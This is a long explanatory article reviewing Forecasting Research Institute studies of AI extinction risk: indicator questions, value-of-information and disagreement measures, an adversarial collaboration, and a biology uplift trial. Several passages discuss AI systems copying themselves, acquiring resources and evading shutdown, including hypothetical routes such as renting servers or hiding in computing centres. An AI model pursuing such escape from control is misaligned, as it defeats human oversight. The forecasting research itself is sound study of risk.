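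The 2030 result holds even without one unusual respondent's 25% answer. The seven interview questions average 1.2% of maximum VOI, compared with a little over 0.1% for the platform questions. Leaving out that answer lowers the interview average to about 0.8%, still around six times the platform average.

The comparison is a bigger problem. The platform questions included whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster, whether AI could generate a full-length film on request, and whether the RoboCup organisation would declare its goal in robot football achieved. People enjoy forecasting such things, but nobody had picked these questions for what they reveal about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues accept this. They say that a deliberate search for informative questions unsurprisingly finds more of them, and that the result is still useful to anyone who might otherwise take questions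 from a platform. Giving the same experts an hour to write down warning signs without a tree, or running a Delphi panel, would have been a harder test, but FRI did neither.

The interview questions had also passed a selection that the platform questions had not. What the abstract calls "the average conditional trees-generated question" is the average of a shortlist of 13. The two questions that FRI drew at random from the bottom half scored 0.02% and 0.26% with the superforecasters, about the same on average as the platform questions. Two questions are too few to prove much, but they fit the suspicion that interviewing an expert produces many ordinary questions and a few good ones. If so, much of the gain has to come from picking out the good ones, and the screening was the weakest part of the study.

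The experts' ratings support the result less clearly. The experts rated only two of the platform questions. The question about a long-standing bet on whether a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029 ranked last among their questions for 2030. The question about AI matching graduate students on an exam ranked third among all the questions they rated.

Readers also can't rely on the order within the table. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in either group, and nearly all the p-values were 1. They describe the ratings as a demonstration of the method and expect a larger study to produce noticeably different ones. The shares are also small in absolute terms. Learning the answer to an average interview question for 2030 would remove about 1% of a superforecaster's uncertainty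 about extinction.

### What each group wanted to know

The superforecasters got most of their information from questions about concrete harm, such as deaths or people losing access to their money. The experts cared more about alignment and how capable AI becomes. Both groups ranked the question about money and voting first among those for 2030, and rated the one about the shutdown of a power-seeking AI fairly highly. They had nearly opposite opinions of four other questions. The superforecasters valued the one about extinction-level pathogens, while the experts valued those about autonomous purchasing, the two-hour examination and the absence of aligned AGI.

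The experts gave their highest rating to the question about the absence of aligned AGI, but it is not clear what the question measures. It resolves "yes" unless, by 2070, some system does very well on tests of general knowledge and programming and also convinces leading safety researchers that it is aligned. So the answer is "yes" if powerful AI is widespread but nobody can trust it, and also if nobody builds powerful AI by then. A "yes" would multiply the experts' estimate of the risk by 1.5 on average, and the superforecasters' by 0.8. The superforecasters' figure is probably below 1 because some of them read "no aligned AGI" as "no AGI", so part of the gap between the groups may come from the wording.

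The clearest pattern in the experts' answers was that their questions for 2050 to 2070 were more informative than those for 2030, averaging 5.9% of maximum VOI against 0.63%. The difference was significant (p = .043) and held when any single question or respondent was removed. This is bad news for anyone who wants early warning, because the answers these experts would find most informative will not be known for decades. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed between the two periods, at 1.5% and 1.2%.

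FRI also sorted all its questions by topic and compared them with 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms. Alignment made up 20% of the topic labels for the interview questions and 12% for the platform questions, while harms from AI made up 20% and 7%. One member of the team compared the experts' 31 ideas about alignment with the platform questions on the same themes, and judged that the platforms had mostly or fully covered only two of the ideas. This is one person's rating of her own team's work, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that forecasting platforms were missing some of the questions experts care about.

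McCaslin and colleagues cautiously suggest that government officials who mainly track AI capabilities and investment may overvalue those signals. The experts' ratings don't fit this suggestion well. They rated the two-hour examination, a pure capability question, above the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, and autonomous purchasing ranked second among their questions for 2030.

Even if larger samples confirmed the differences between the groups, the study could not show what caused them. Every expert was worried about AI and every superforecaster was sceptical, so the cause could be professional knowledge, forecasting skill, or how worried people already were.

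### Four questions at once

A tree with several events requires estimates of how likely the events are to occur together, which ratings of single questions don't provide. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters filled in a spreadsheet that covered four of their top questions: access to money and voting, extinction-level pathogens, a million deaths, and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. For each of the 16 possible combinations of yes-or-no answers, they gave the probability of that combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100%, and the spreadsheet displayed the overall extinction risk that a person's answers implied.

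FRI published the full tree and a simpler one with only two of the events, pathogens and deaths. The simpler tree starts from the superforecasters' average extinction estimate, which was 0.94% by then. On one branch, experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible, and by 2050 AI causes more than a million deaths and the response is ineffective. The superforecasters gave this branch a probability of 2.82%. If it happens, their estimate of extinction rises to 6.21%, 6.6 times the starting figure. The probability that both events happen and extinction follows is therefore 2.82% times 6.21%, or 0.18%. This is nearly a fifth of the superforecasters' total extinction risk, on a branch they consider very unlikely. If neither event happens, their estimate falls by half.

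If all four events happen, the group's estimate rises to 10.7 times its starting value, and if none do, it falls to 0.3 times that value. Nobody could have worked out these figures from the ratings of single events. The average relative risks in the earlier surveys were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Their product is more than 1,400, which would raise even a starting estimate of 0.1% above 100%. Part of the difference comes from the upward bias in averages of ratios. The events also overlap, so a forecaster who has already seen AI cause a million deaths would learn less from the shutdown of a power-seeking system.

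The starting figure deserves some suspicion. The average had been 0.25% in July 2023, and it rose because two people raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues don't know whether events in the meantime or the exercise itself caused the changes. In a group of seven, one person at 4.2% contributes 0.6 percentage points to an average of 0.94%, so that person's views probably dominate the branches too. The experts have no such tree because they never rated combinations, and their published diagram places three separate questions side by side.

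### The cost, and questions written by machines

The procedure took three interviewers, eight question writers and a good deal of other people's time. Superforecasters were each asked to spend more than four hours on the main survey alone. The experts were happy to talk for an hour and often said the format had made them think in new ways, but they were much less keen to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues would reserve the full procedure for important topics with large budgets. For most purposes, they suggest shorter interviews and only one or two finished questions from each. They also suggest paying a crowd to propose questions, or using language models to write and filter them.

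Language models can now do much of the work of writing forecasting questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasters. AI agents that can search the web propose rough questions based on 2,500 texts, mainly news articles. Other agents add resolution criteria, and a further set rejects questions that look ambiguous, hard to resolve or too easy. In the autumn of 2025, the system narrowed 14,073 drafts to 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of the year. The agents needed web search because without it they wrote questions that sounded plausible but made no sense, such as whether a space mission would launch in 2025 when its operators had already moved it to 2026.

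An expert forecaster then tried to resolve 100 of the questions by hand and found three impossible to resolve, one of them only because a US government shutdown had interrupted the data. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the system's questions are unusable, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. Their margin of error runs from 1% to 8%, so the system's questions may not be better than those written by humans, but they are evidently not much worse. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the system's questions accepted about three quarters, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

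These tests check whether a question is clear, answerable and hard enough to be worth forecasting. FutureSearch wanted questions for comparing AI forecasters, and more capable models did forecast them more accurately. The questions cover serious topics, such as regulation, court cases and the diplomacy around the war in Gaza. But they are not linked to any ultimate question, so their answers can't be informative in the sense that FRI measures.

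*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) comes closer to FRI's purpose. This self-published system, which runs on FutureSearch's tools, turns claims from research papers and other texts on subjects such as AI governance and biosecurity into forecasting questions. Its first runs reduced more than 300 drafts to 16 finished questions, typically at a cost of $15 to $30 for all six projects together. A language model scores the drafts on six qualities, and a quarter of the total depends on what Hillebrandt calls "marginal information value". Unlike VOI, this measures how little existing research covers the question. A question about the adoption of an obscure technical standard could score well because nobody has studied it, even if the answer would not change any estimate of extinction risk.

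Neither project measured VOI in its tests. Researchers could do so by putting machine-written questions and interview questions in the same survey, without labeling which are which, and asking the same people for P(c) and P(U|c). Having a language model guess how much each answer would change the experts' forecasts would be cheaper, but FRI's five stand-ins got the 2030 questions backwards even though they knew those experts personally.

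## Questions that would narrow a disagreement

The interviews produced questions whose answers would inform a worried expert or a sceptical superforecaster, but they couldn't show whether the same answer would bring the two closer to agreement. In April and May 2023, FRI brought both sides together to look for questions whose answers would reduce their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened, and a journal version covering two studies appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

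The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI chose it partly because of complaints about the XPT. *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a participant, Peter McCluskey, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. McCluskey also thought the tournament tried to persuade people on too many questions, and would have preferred to focus on a few core cruxes.

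### Eight weeks of argument

FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had given good reasons for it. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

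The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The sceptics first read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most later attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

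The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was the public and political response to AI that spring, when GPT-4 had just come out and regulators had begun to react. Only one cited something like an argument about the risk itself, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. At the end, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the other group was at 2.4%, so the two groups still didn't overlap.

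Adversarial collaborations sometimes change minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars in such projects often run new studies together, while FRI's participants had only each other's arguments, and the evidence they were looking for would not arrive until 2030.

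### What each side wanted to know

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that each participant answered in about ten minutes. It developed four of these further, for an hour's work each. The table gives some of the highest-ranked questions that resolve by 2030, with each group's median probability for the event and median share of maximum VOI.

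| Event by 2030 | Worried: probability | Worried: share | Sceptics: probability | Sceptics: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% | 2.43% | 3% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2.04% | 2% | 0.00% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 1.51% | 5% | 0.01% |
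| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1.35% | 1% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 0.43% | 5% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0.45% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects inference more than following the crowd. If someone whose reasoning you trust has changed her mind by 2030, she has probably seen something that would convince you too. Both groups trusted the other side less. The worried group would learn a little if superforecasters changed their minds, but the median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers did.

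Rosenberg and colleagues say that, apart from this, the two groups' top cruxes had nothing in common. That result depends partly on the ranking method. The researchers ranked questions by raw VOI, which put the question about self-copying AI eighth for the sceptics. By share of maximum VOI, it came second for the sceptics and was also among the worried group's leading questions.

Six questions were of no value to the median person in either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment, and whether the parties would divide over AI as they have over the environment. Even a question about an alarming event can have no value. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, one sceptic with an estimate of 3% gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures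 at least a hundred people, but would stay at 3% if it happened.

These answers were often hasty. One question asked about "escalating warning shots", two separate incidents in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the worried participants' median estimate if this happened was 37%. When FRI asked again and gave participants an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. When Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for chance, a few of the top questions still ranked high, but most of the ranking did not hold up.

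### Measuring whether a gap will shrink

VOI concerns one person at a time. For two people, FRI uses the value of discrimination (VOD), which is their current disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer to the question. The answer should narrow their disagreement if VOD is positive and widen it if VOD is negative.

To measure disagreement, one asks how much each person would gain in expected logarithmic score by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. The two gains are Kullback-Leibler divergences, the same quantity as in the VOI formula, and their sum is

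J(*p*, *q*) = D(*p*, *q*) + D(*q*, *p*) = (*p* − *q*) × ln( *p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)) ).

At the end of the project, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, which gives a J of 1.06 nats. J is zero only when two people agree exactly, so no question could reduce it by more than 1.06 nats.

The two people may disagree about how likely the event is, so the calculation needs a single probability for it. FRI converts each person's probability into odds, takes the geometric mean (the square root of the two odds multiplied together), and converts the result back into a probability, *w*. Then

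VOD = J(now) − [*w* × J(after yes) + (1 − *w*) × J(after no)].

Here are two invented questions for a worried person at 20% and a sceptic at 0.12%.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Event's probability: worried, sceptic | 20%, 20% | 70%, 5% |
| Pooled probability *w* | 20% | 26% |
| Estimates after yes: worried, sceptic | 30%, 0.4% | 26%, 1.5% |
| Disagreement after yes | 1.38 | 0.77 |
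| Estimates after no: worried, sceptic | 17.5%, 0.05% | 6%, 0.047% |
| Disagreement after no | 1.06 | 0.29 |
| Expected disagreement | 1.12 | 0.42 |

Answering the first question would increase the two people's expected disagreement by about 6%, while answering the second would reduce it by about 60%. The first looks like a good crux because both people would raise their risk estimates if the event happened, and the sceptic's would more than triple.

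### Why they have to disagree about the event

When two people give the event the same probability, learning whether it happens won't, on average, bring their estimates closer. This is easiest to see in percentage points. Each person's present estimate is the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer. Both people use the same weights, so the present gap between them is the weighted average of the two later gaps. In the first example, the gap is 29.6 points after a "yes" and 17.45 after a "no". Weighted by 20% and 80%, these average 19.88 points, which is the present gap between 20% and 0.12%.

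J adds a small penalty because it is convex, meaning that J for two averaged estimates is never larger than the average of J for the estimates that went into them. In symbols, if *p* = *w p*₁ + (1 − *w*) *p*₀ and *q* = *w q*₁ + (1 − *w*) *q*₀, then

J(*p*, *q*) ≤ *w* J(*p*₁, *q*₁) + (1 − *w*) J(*p*₀, *q*₀).

The left side of the inequality is the disagreement now and the right side is the expected disagreement later, so VOD is at most zero when both people share the same *w*. A question can therefore have a positive VOD only if they disagree about the chance of the event.

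In the second example, both people expect the gap between them to narrow, and each expects the other to move. The worried person thinks the event is likely, so she expects it to surprise the sceptic, who would end up at about 1.1% on average. The sceptic thinks the event is unlikely and expects the worried person to come down to about 7%.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an extreme case. Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99.3% of their disagreement, because they disagree almost entirely about how likely it is.

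A question can be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two people give the event different probabilities, but that difference isn't enough. The worried person's estimate of the risk has much further to move than the sceptic's, so the gap usually narrows when she gets better news than she expected. A good crux is therefore usually a bad sign that she expects and the sceptic doesn't, or a good sign that the sceptic expects and she doesn't. If she expects good news more than the sceptic does, their pooled probability of that news is lower than her own, and the gap can be expected to grow.

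### The best crux and the worst

FRI calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant and took the median. The question with the highest median VOD asks whether ARC Evals or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and escape deactivation outside a controlled setting. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The ten-minute and one-hour versions of the question together were the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

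For the median pair, the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement on average. The sceptic, under the alias Blake, put the risk at 0.20%, and the worried participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which pool to 22%. A "yes" would move Blake to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. A "no" would move Blake to 0.196% and Yael to 19.4%, narrowing it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues translate the 5.35% into 1.2 of the pair's 22.7 percentage points, but weighting the two gaps by the pooled probabilities gives about 1.0.

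This pair would agree more if nothing alarming turned up, because the worried participant would become a little less worried. Across the groups, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1% after a "yes", but the median sceptic gave a "yes" only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the expected result.

A question can narrow a disagreement more when the two people also disagree about how likely the event is, as another pair shows. Riley, a worried participant who put the risk at 30%, gave a "yes" a 55% chance. Flint, a sceptic who put the risk at 1.1%, gave it 1%. The answer would remove 23% of their disagreement, more than four times as much as for Blake and Yael.

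The worst question was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. It would increase the median pair's disagreement by 10%. Riley gave this a 20% chance, and would go down to 15% if it happened or up to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, the sceptic in this pair, gave it a 1% chance and would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Most likely, the researchers won't halve their estimates, and Riley will become more worried while Claire's estimate stays the same.

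A question about whether explosive economic growth, defined as more than 15% in some year, would occur by 2070 also did badly. The worried group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. It was the worried group's most informative question, at 8.9% of maximum VOI, but answering it would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 5%. Ten participants would become more worried if such growth occurred, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought that growth on this scale would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

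The best question that 22 people found in two months would close about a twentieth of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that this may be normal, because if one question could settle a large disagreement, the parties would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob shows that one question can logically settle a large disagreement, but this requires unusual beliefs. For a "yes" to raise the sceptic's forecast from 0.12% to 20%, she can give the event at most a 0.6% chance without being incoherent. For a "no" to lower the worried person's forecast to near 0.12%, she would have to believe that almost every path to catastrophe requires that event to happen by 2030. Yael's forecast would still be 19.4% after a "no", because things could go wrong in the following 70 years.

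### Explanations of the remaining gap

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the disagreement. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summaries of the other side's arguments resembled that side's own. Both groups listed, for example, the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for low risk and the difficulty of alignment as an argument for high risk. The test is easy to pass, since people can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But the results make it unlikely that the sceptics had never heard the case for worrying.

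#### Longer horizons

Many of the sceptics said they also expected AI to become very powerful and possibly dangerous, but later than the worried group did. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy such systems widely. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

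FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The worried group put the chance of such an outcome in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups agree more at longer horizons.

The wider definition seems to account for more of the agreement than the longer horizon does. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, the medians were 35% and 7.6%, a ratio of less than five. Extending the period to a thousand years lowers that ratio to 1.3, a smaller drop. The two groups may agree that AI could do great harm and still disagree about whether it would cause an existential catastrophe.

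The two groups disagree about whether AI will kill most of humanity, as well as whether it will kill everyone. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

#### Different starting points

The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would need many things to go wrong in a row: someone would have to build a superintelligent system, its goals would have to be incompatible with human survival, every safeguard would have to fail, and the system would have to kill every last person. The worried participants started from the extinction of many other large mammals as humans spread across the continents. They thought human survival would need a long series of things to go right.

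One of the worried participants, Teshi, called these ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Both multiply the probabilities of the steps an outcome requires. If extinction requires five independent steps with a 50% chance each, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five such steps, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Forecasters can't use the multiplication to decide which outcome to break into steps.

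A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann suggests that the participants' priors matter a great deal here. According to the summary in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's rationality and current estimates. The paper also calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. The participants shared their estimates for two months and still disagreed, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. Their priors may have differed, or they may have doubted each other's rationality, and the theorem doesn't show which.

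#### Trust in theoretical argument

Several sceptics said they had followed the theoretical case but didn't think such arguments deserved much weight. They had seen plausible theories about technology fail before, and one mentioned the fears about the Y2K bug. They thought a story about how a catastrophe could happen was no basis for estimating its probability, and they wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous first. They most often had in mind instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with almost any goal will find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They accepted that this might be true of advanced AI but didn't think anyone had shown it to be likely.

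The worried participants replied that past frequencies are a poor guide to something that has never happened, and that different historical comparisons point in different directions, so someone has to reason about the technology itself. One thought the basic case was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

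The forecasts fit these accounts. If experts accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, the median worried participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics reacted more to demonstrations, such as an AI system that evades shutdown. The alignment question is an imperfect test because the worried group would choose the experts, so the answers depend on trust in those people as well as trust in theory.

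#### Selection of participants

FRI picked people from the two ends of the range, so the project began with a larger gap than the one between the typical expert and the typical superforecaster in the XPT. The sceptics had also finished several months of argument in that tournament with forecasts below 1%, so earlier attempts to persuade them had failed. This was a sensible way to choose participants because FRI wanted strong, well-informed disagreement, but it means the project provides little evidence about how easily other forecasters would change their minds.

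Selection also makes it hard to attribute the gap to expertise. Two of the sceptics were domain experts, and several of the worried participants had strong public records as forecasters. The groups may also have differed in temperament, but nobody gave them a personality test. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, so Rosenberg and colleagues wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the worried group would score higher on openness to experience.

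### The reasoning behind the cruxes

A list of cruxes may frustrate readers who want to know how either group thinks the future will go. It shows that an event would move someone's estimate from 25% to 30%, but not what she thinks would happen next or why. A median can also hide opposite reactions to the same event. In the worried group, the median estimate after a "yes" from the evaluators was 25%, unchanged from the starting figure. Some members would worry more because dangerous AI had come sooner than they expected, while others would worry less because good tests had caught the problem in time. One said she didn't know how the two effects would balance.

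People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. AI might "evade deactivation" by renting servers from several companies and restarting whenever someone deletes a copy, or by breaking into secure computing centres and hiding there, which is much harder. Someone who already fears AI may picture the break-in, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory demonstration that barely meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would then differ even if both would react the same way to the same event.

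Rosenberg and colleagues expected to disappoint readers looking for a point-by-point refutation of the case for AI risk. They explain that the sceptics offered little of that kind and mostly did not have a rival model of AI with its own detailed predictions. The sceptics' main reason for a low estimate was that complicated predictions about the distant future tend to fail. Sceptical readers may be equally disappointed that the worried group could not always say exactly how a catastrophe would happen. The report includes many of the participants' own explanations and samples of their exchanges, but FRI did not collect detailed reasons for the ten-minute forecasts, which make up most of the list.

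This is a fair reply about the sceptics, but it is less convincing about the worried group, whose members did have models and disagreed among themselves about what the same evidence would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues propose looking for schools of thought within each group by finding people who respond to the same questions in the same way. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, is more direct. It sorts each side's case into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Forecasters could do the same before they propose cruxes, and then say which premise each event would test.

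## Whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would

Every VOI and VOD figure depends on what people say they would believe if an event happened. Small errors in those answers matter a lot. For example, a forecaster might put the risk at 1%, give an indicator event a 10% chance, and say the event would move her to 4%. Her answers imply that the event's share of maximum VOI is 5.6%. If it would really move her only to 2%, the true share is 0.8%, a seventh as much.

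McCaslin and colleagues admit they don't know whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. They suggest surveying their participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved, and trying the method on subjects where the answers come sooner. FRI has already run a version on baseball games.

If one forecaster doesn't change her estimate as she said she would, that is weak evidence that she misjudged herself. Suppose she says her estimate would be 4% if an event happened. She thinks the event has a three-in-four chance of being mild, which would put her at 2%, and a one-in-four chance of being serious, which would put her at 10%, so 4% is her average. If the event turns out to be mild and she moves to 2%, she has been consistent. She will also have heard other news in the meantime, which may have changed her estimate. A fair test therefore needs many forecasters or many questions, and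 outcomes that are known soon after the forecasts. The closest thing to such a test comes from biology.

### A laboratory trial

By early 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, compares using written tests to predict this to judging someone's driving by how well they have memorised the manual.

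*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Active Site ran that summer. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A control group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

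The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, Hong and colleagues could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have seriously reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

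People with access to the models did better on other measures. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the control group, and a larger share of them reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, though the range again included no benefit. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

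### What forecasters expected, and how they reacted

Before the results were available, FRI asked 77 people to predict them and to say how various results would change their estimates of biological risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues report their answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts of how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

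| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. Most people overestimated the novices, and especially the models. The superforecasters came closest to both success rates, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The virologists were furthest off on both, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. Yet their medians imply the smallest relative benefit from the models, a factor of 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters.

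Forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. FRI had asked about a similar outcome in its 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

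The published conditional forecasts are about a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, and 1.3% if half succeeded. The forecasters treated the trial as real but modest evidence, since a fivefold benefit from language models would only about double their estimate.

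Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The group's median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had forecast the trial best had less reason to be surprised, but they reacted in much the same way. Six lowered their estimates, eight left them unchanged and one raised theirs.

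The direction of the changes fits what the forecasters had said. They believed that more capable novices would mean more risk, the novices turned out less capable than they expected, and far more forecasters lowered their estimates than raised them. The size of the changes is harder to judge. The median estimate was 0.3% for a hypothetical result of 5% success, the nearest to the actual result, and 0.2% after the actual result of 5.2%. These medians are close, but the hypothetical trial used newer models.

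Parry and colleagues also give medians for the group, which can't show whether each person did what they said they would. If one forecaster said she would halve her estimate but left it alone, while another said he would leave his alone but halved it, the median could still look consistent. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by the second survey. Their answers were much closer together than before, and copying their peers may explain some of that convergence and some of the fall in their estimates.

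The forecasters learned little about outbreaks from the trial, by the measure used for indicator questions. A person who lowers her forecast from 0.3% to 0.2% learns a little under 1% of the most she could learn, which is about what the superforecasters expected from an average interview question about AI extinction. The forecasters' estimates of whether novices could build a complete virus fell further than their estimates of an outbreak. This makes sense because an outbreak also requires someone to release the virus, by accident or on purpose.

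The forecasters don't expect a repeat to change their estimate of the risk much either. Their median forecast for novices with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, well below the 25% that would double that estimate.

### Estimates that moved without an answer

People also change their estimates of the ultimate outcome when no indicator question has been settled. For example, two superforecasters in the conditional trees study raised their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI about fourfold between July 2023 and early 2024. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the news of those months or thinking through 16 scenarios may have caused the increase.

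If the news changed their minds, they may simply have been learning from events that were not on the list. If the exercise changed their minds, their earlier estimates had left out things they already knew, and the VOIs calculated from those estimates had the wrong starting point. They were hardly new to the subject, since both had already spent weeks discussing AI risk in the adversarial collaboration.

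A fourfold rise is also large compared with the effect these people said most indicator events would have. Of the 15 questions in the main rating table, only two had an average relative risk above four for the superforecasters, and at least one of those averages is mostly due to a single extreme answer. When estimates drift this much by themselves, it will be hard in a 2030 follow-up to separate the effect of how any one question resolved from everything else that happened. It would help to ask people again within days of an indicator event, and to ask a comparison group that had not yet heard about it.

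### Accuracy on AI progress

Another way to decide whose estimates to trust is to see who has been right so far. This can be checked for 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. A fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025.

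| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
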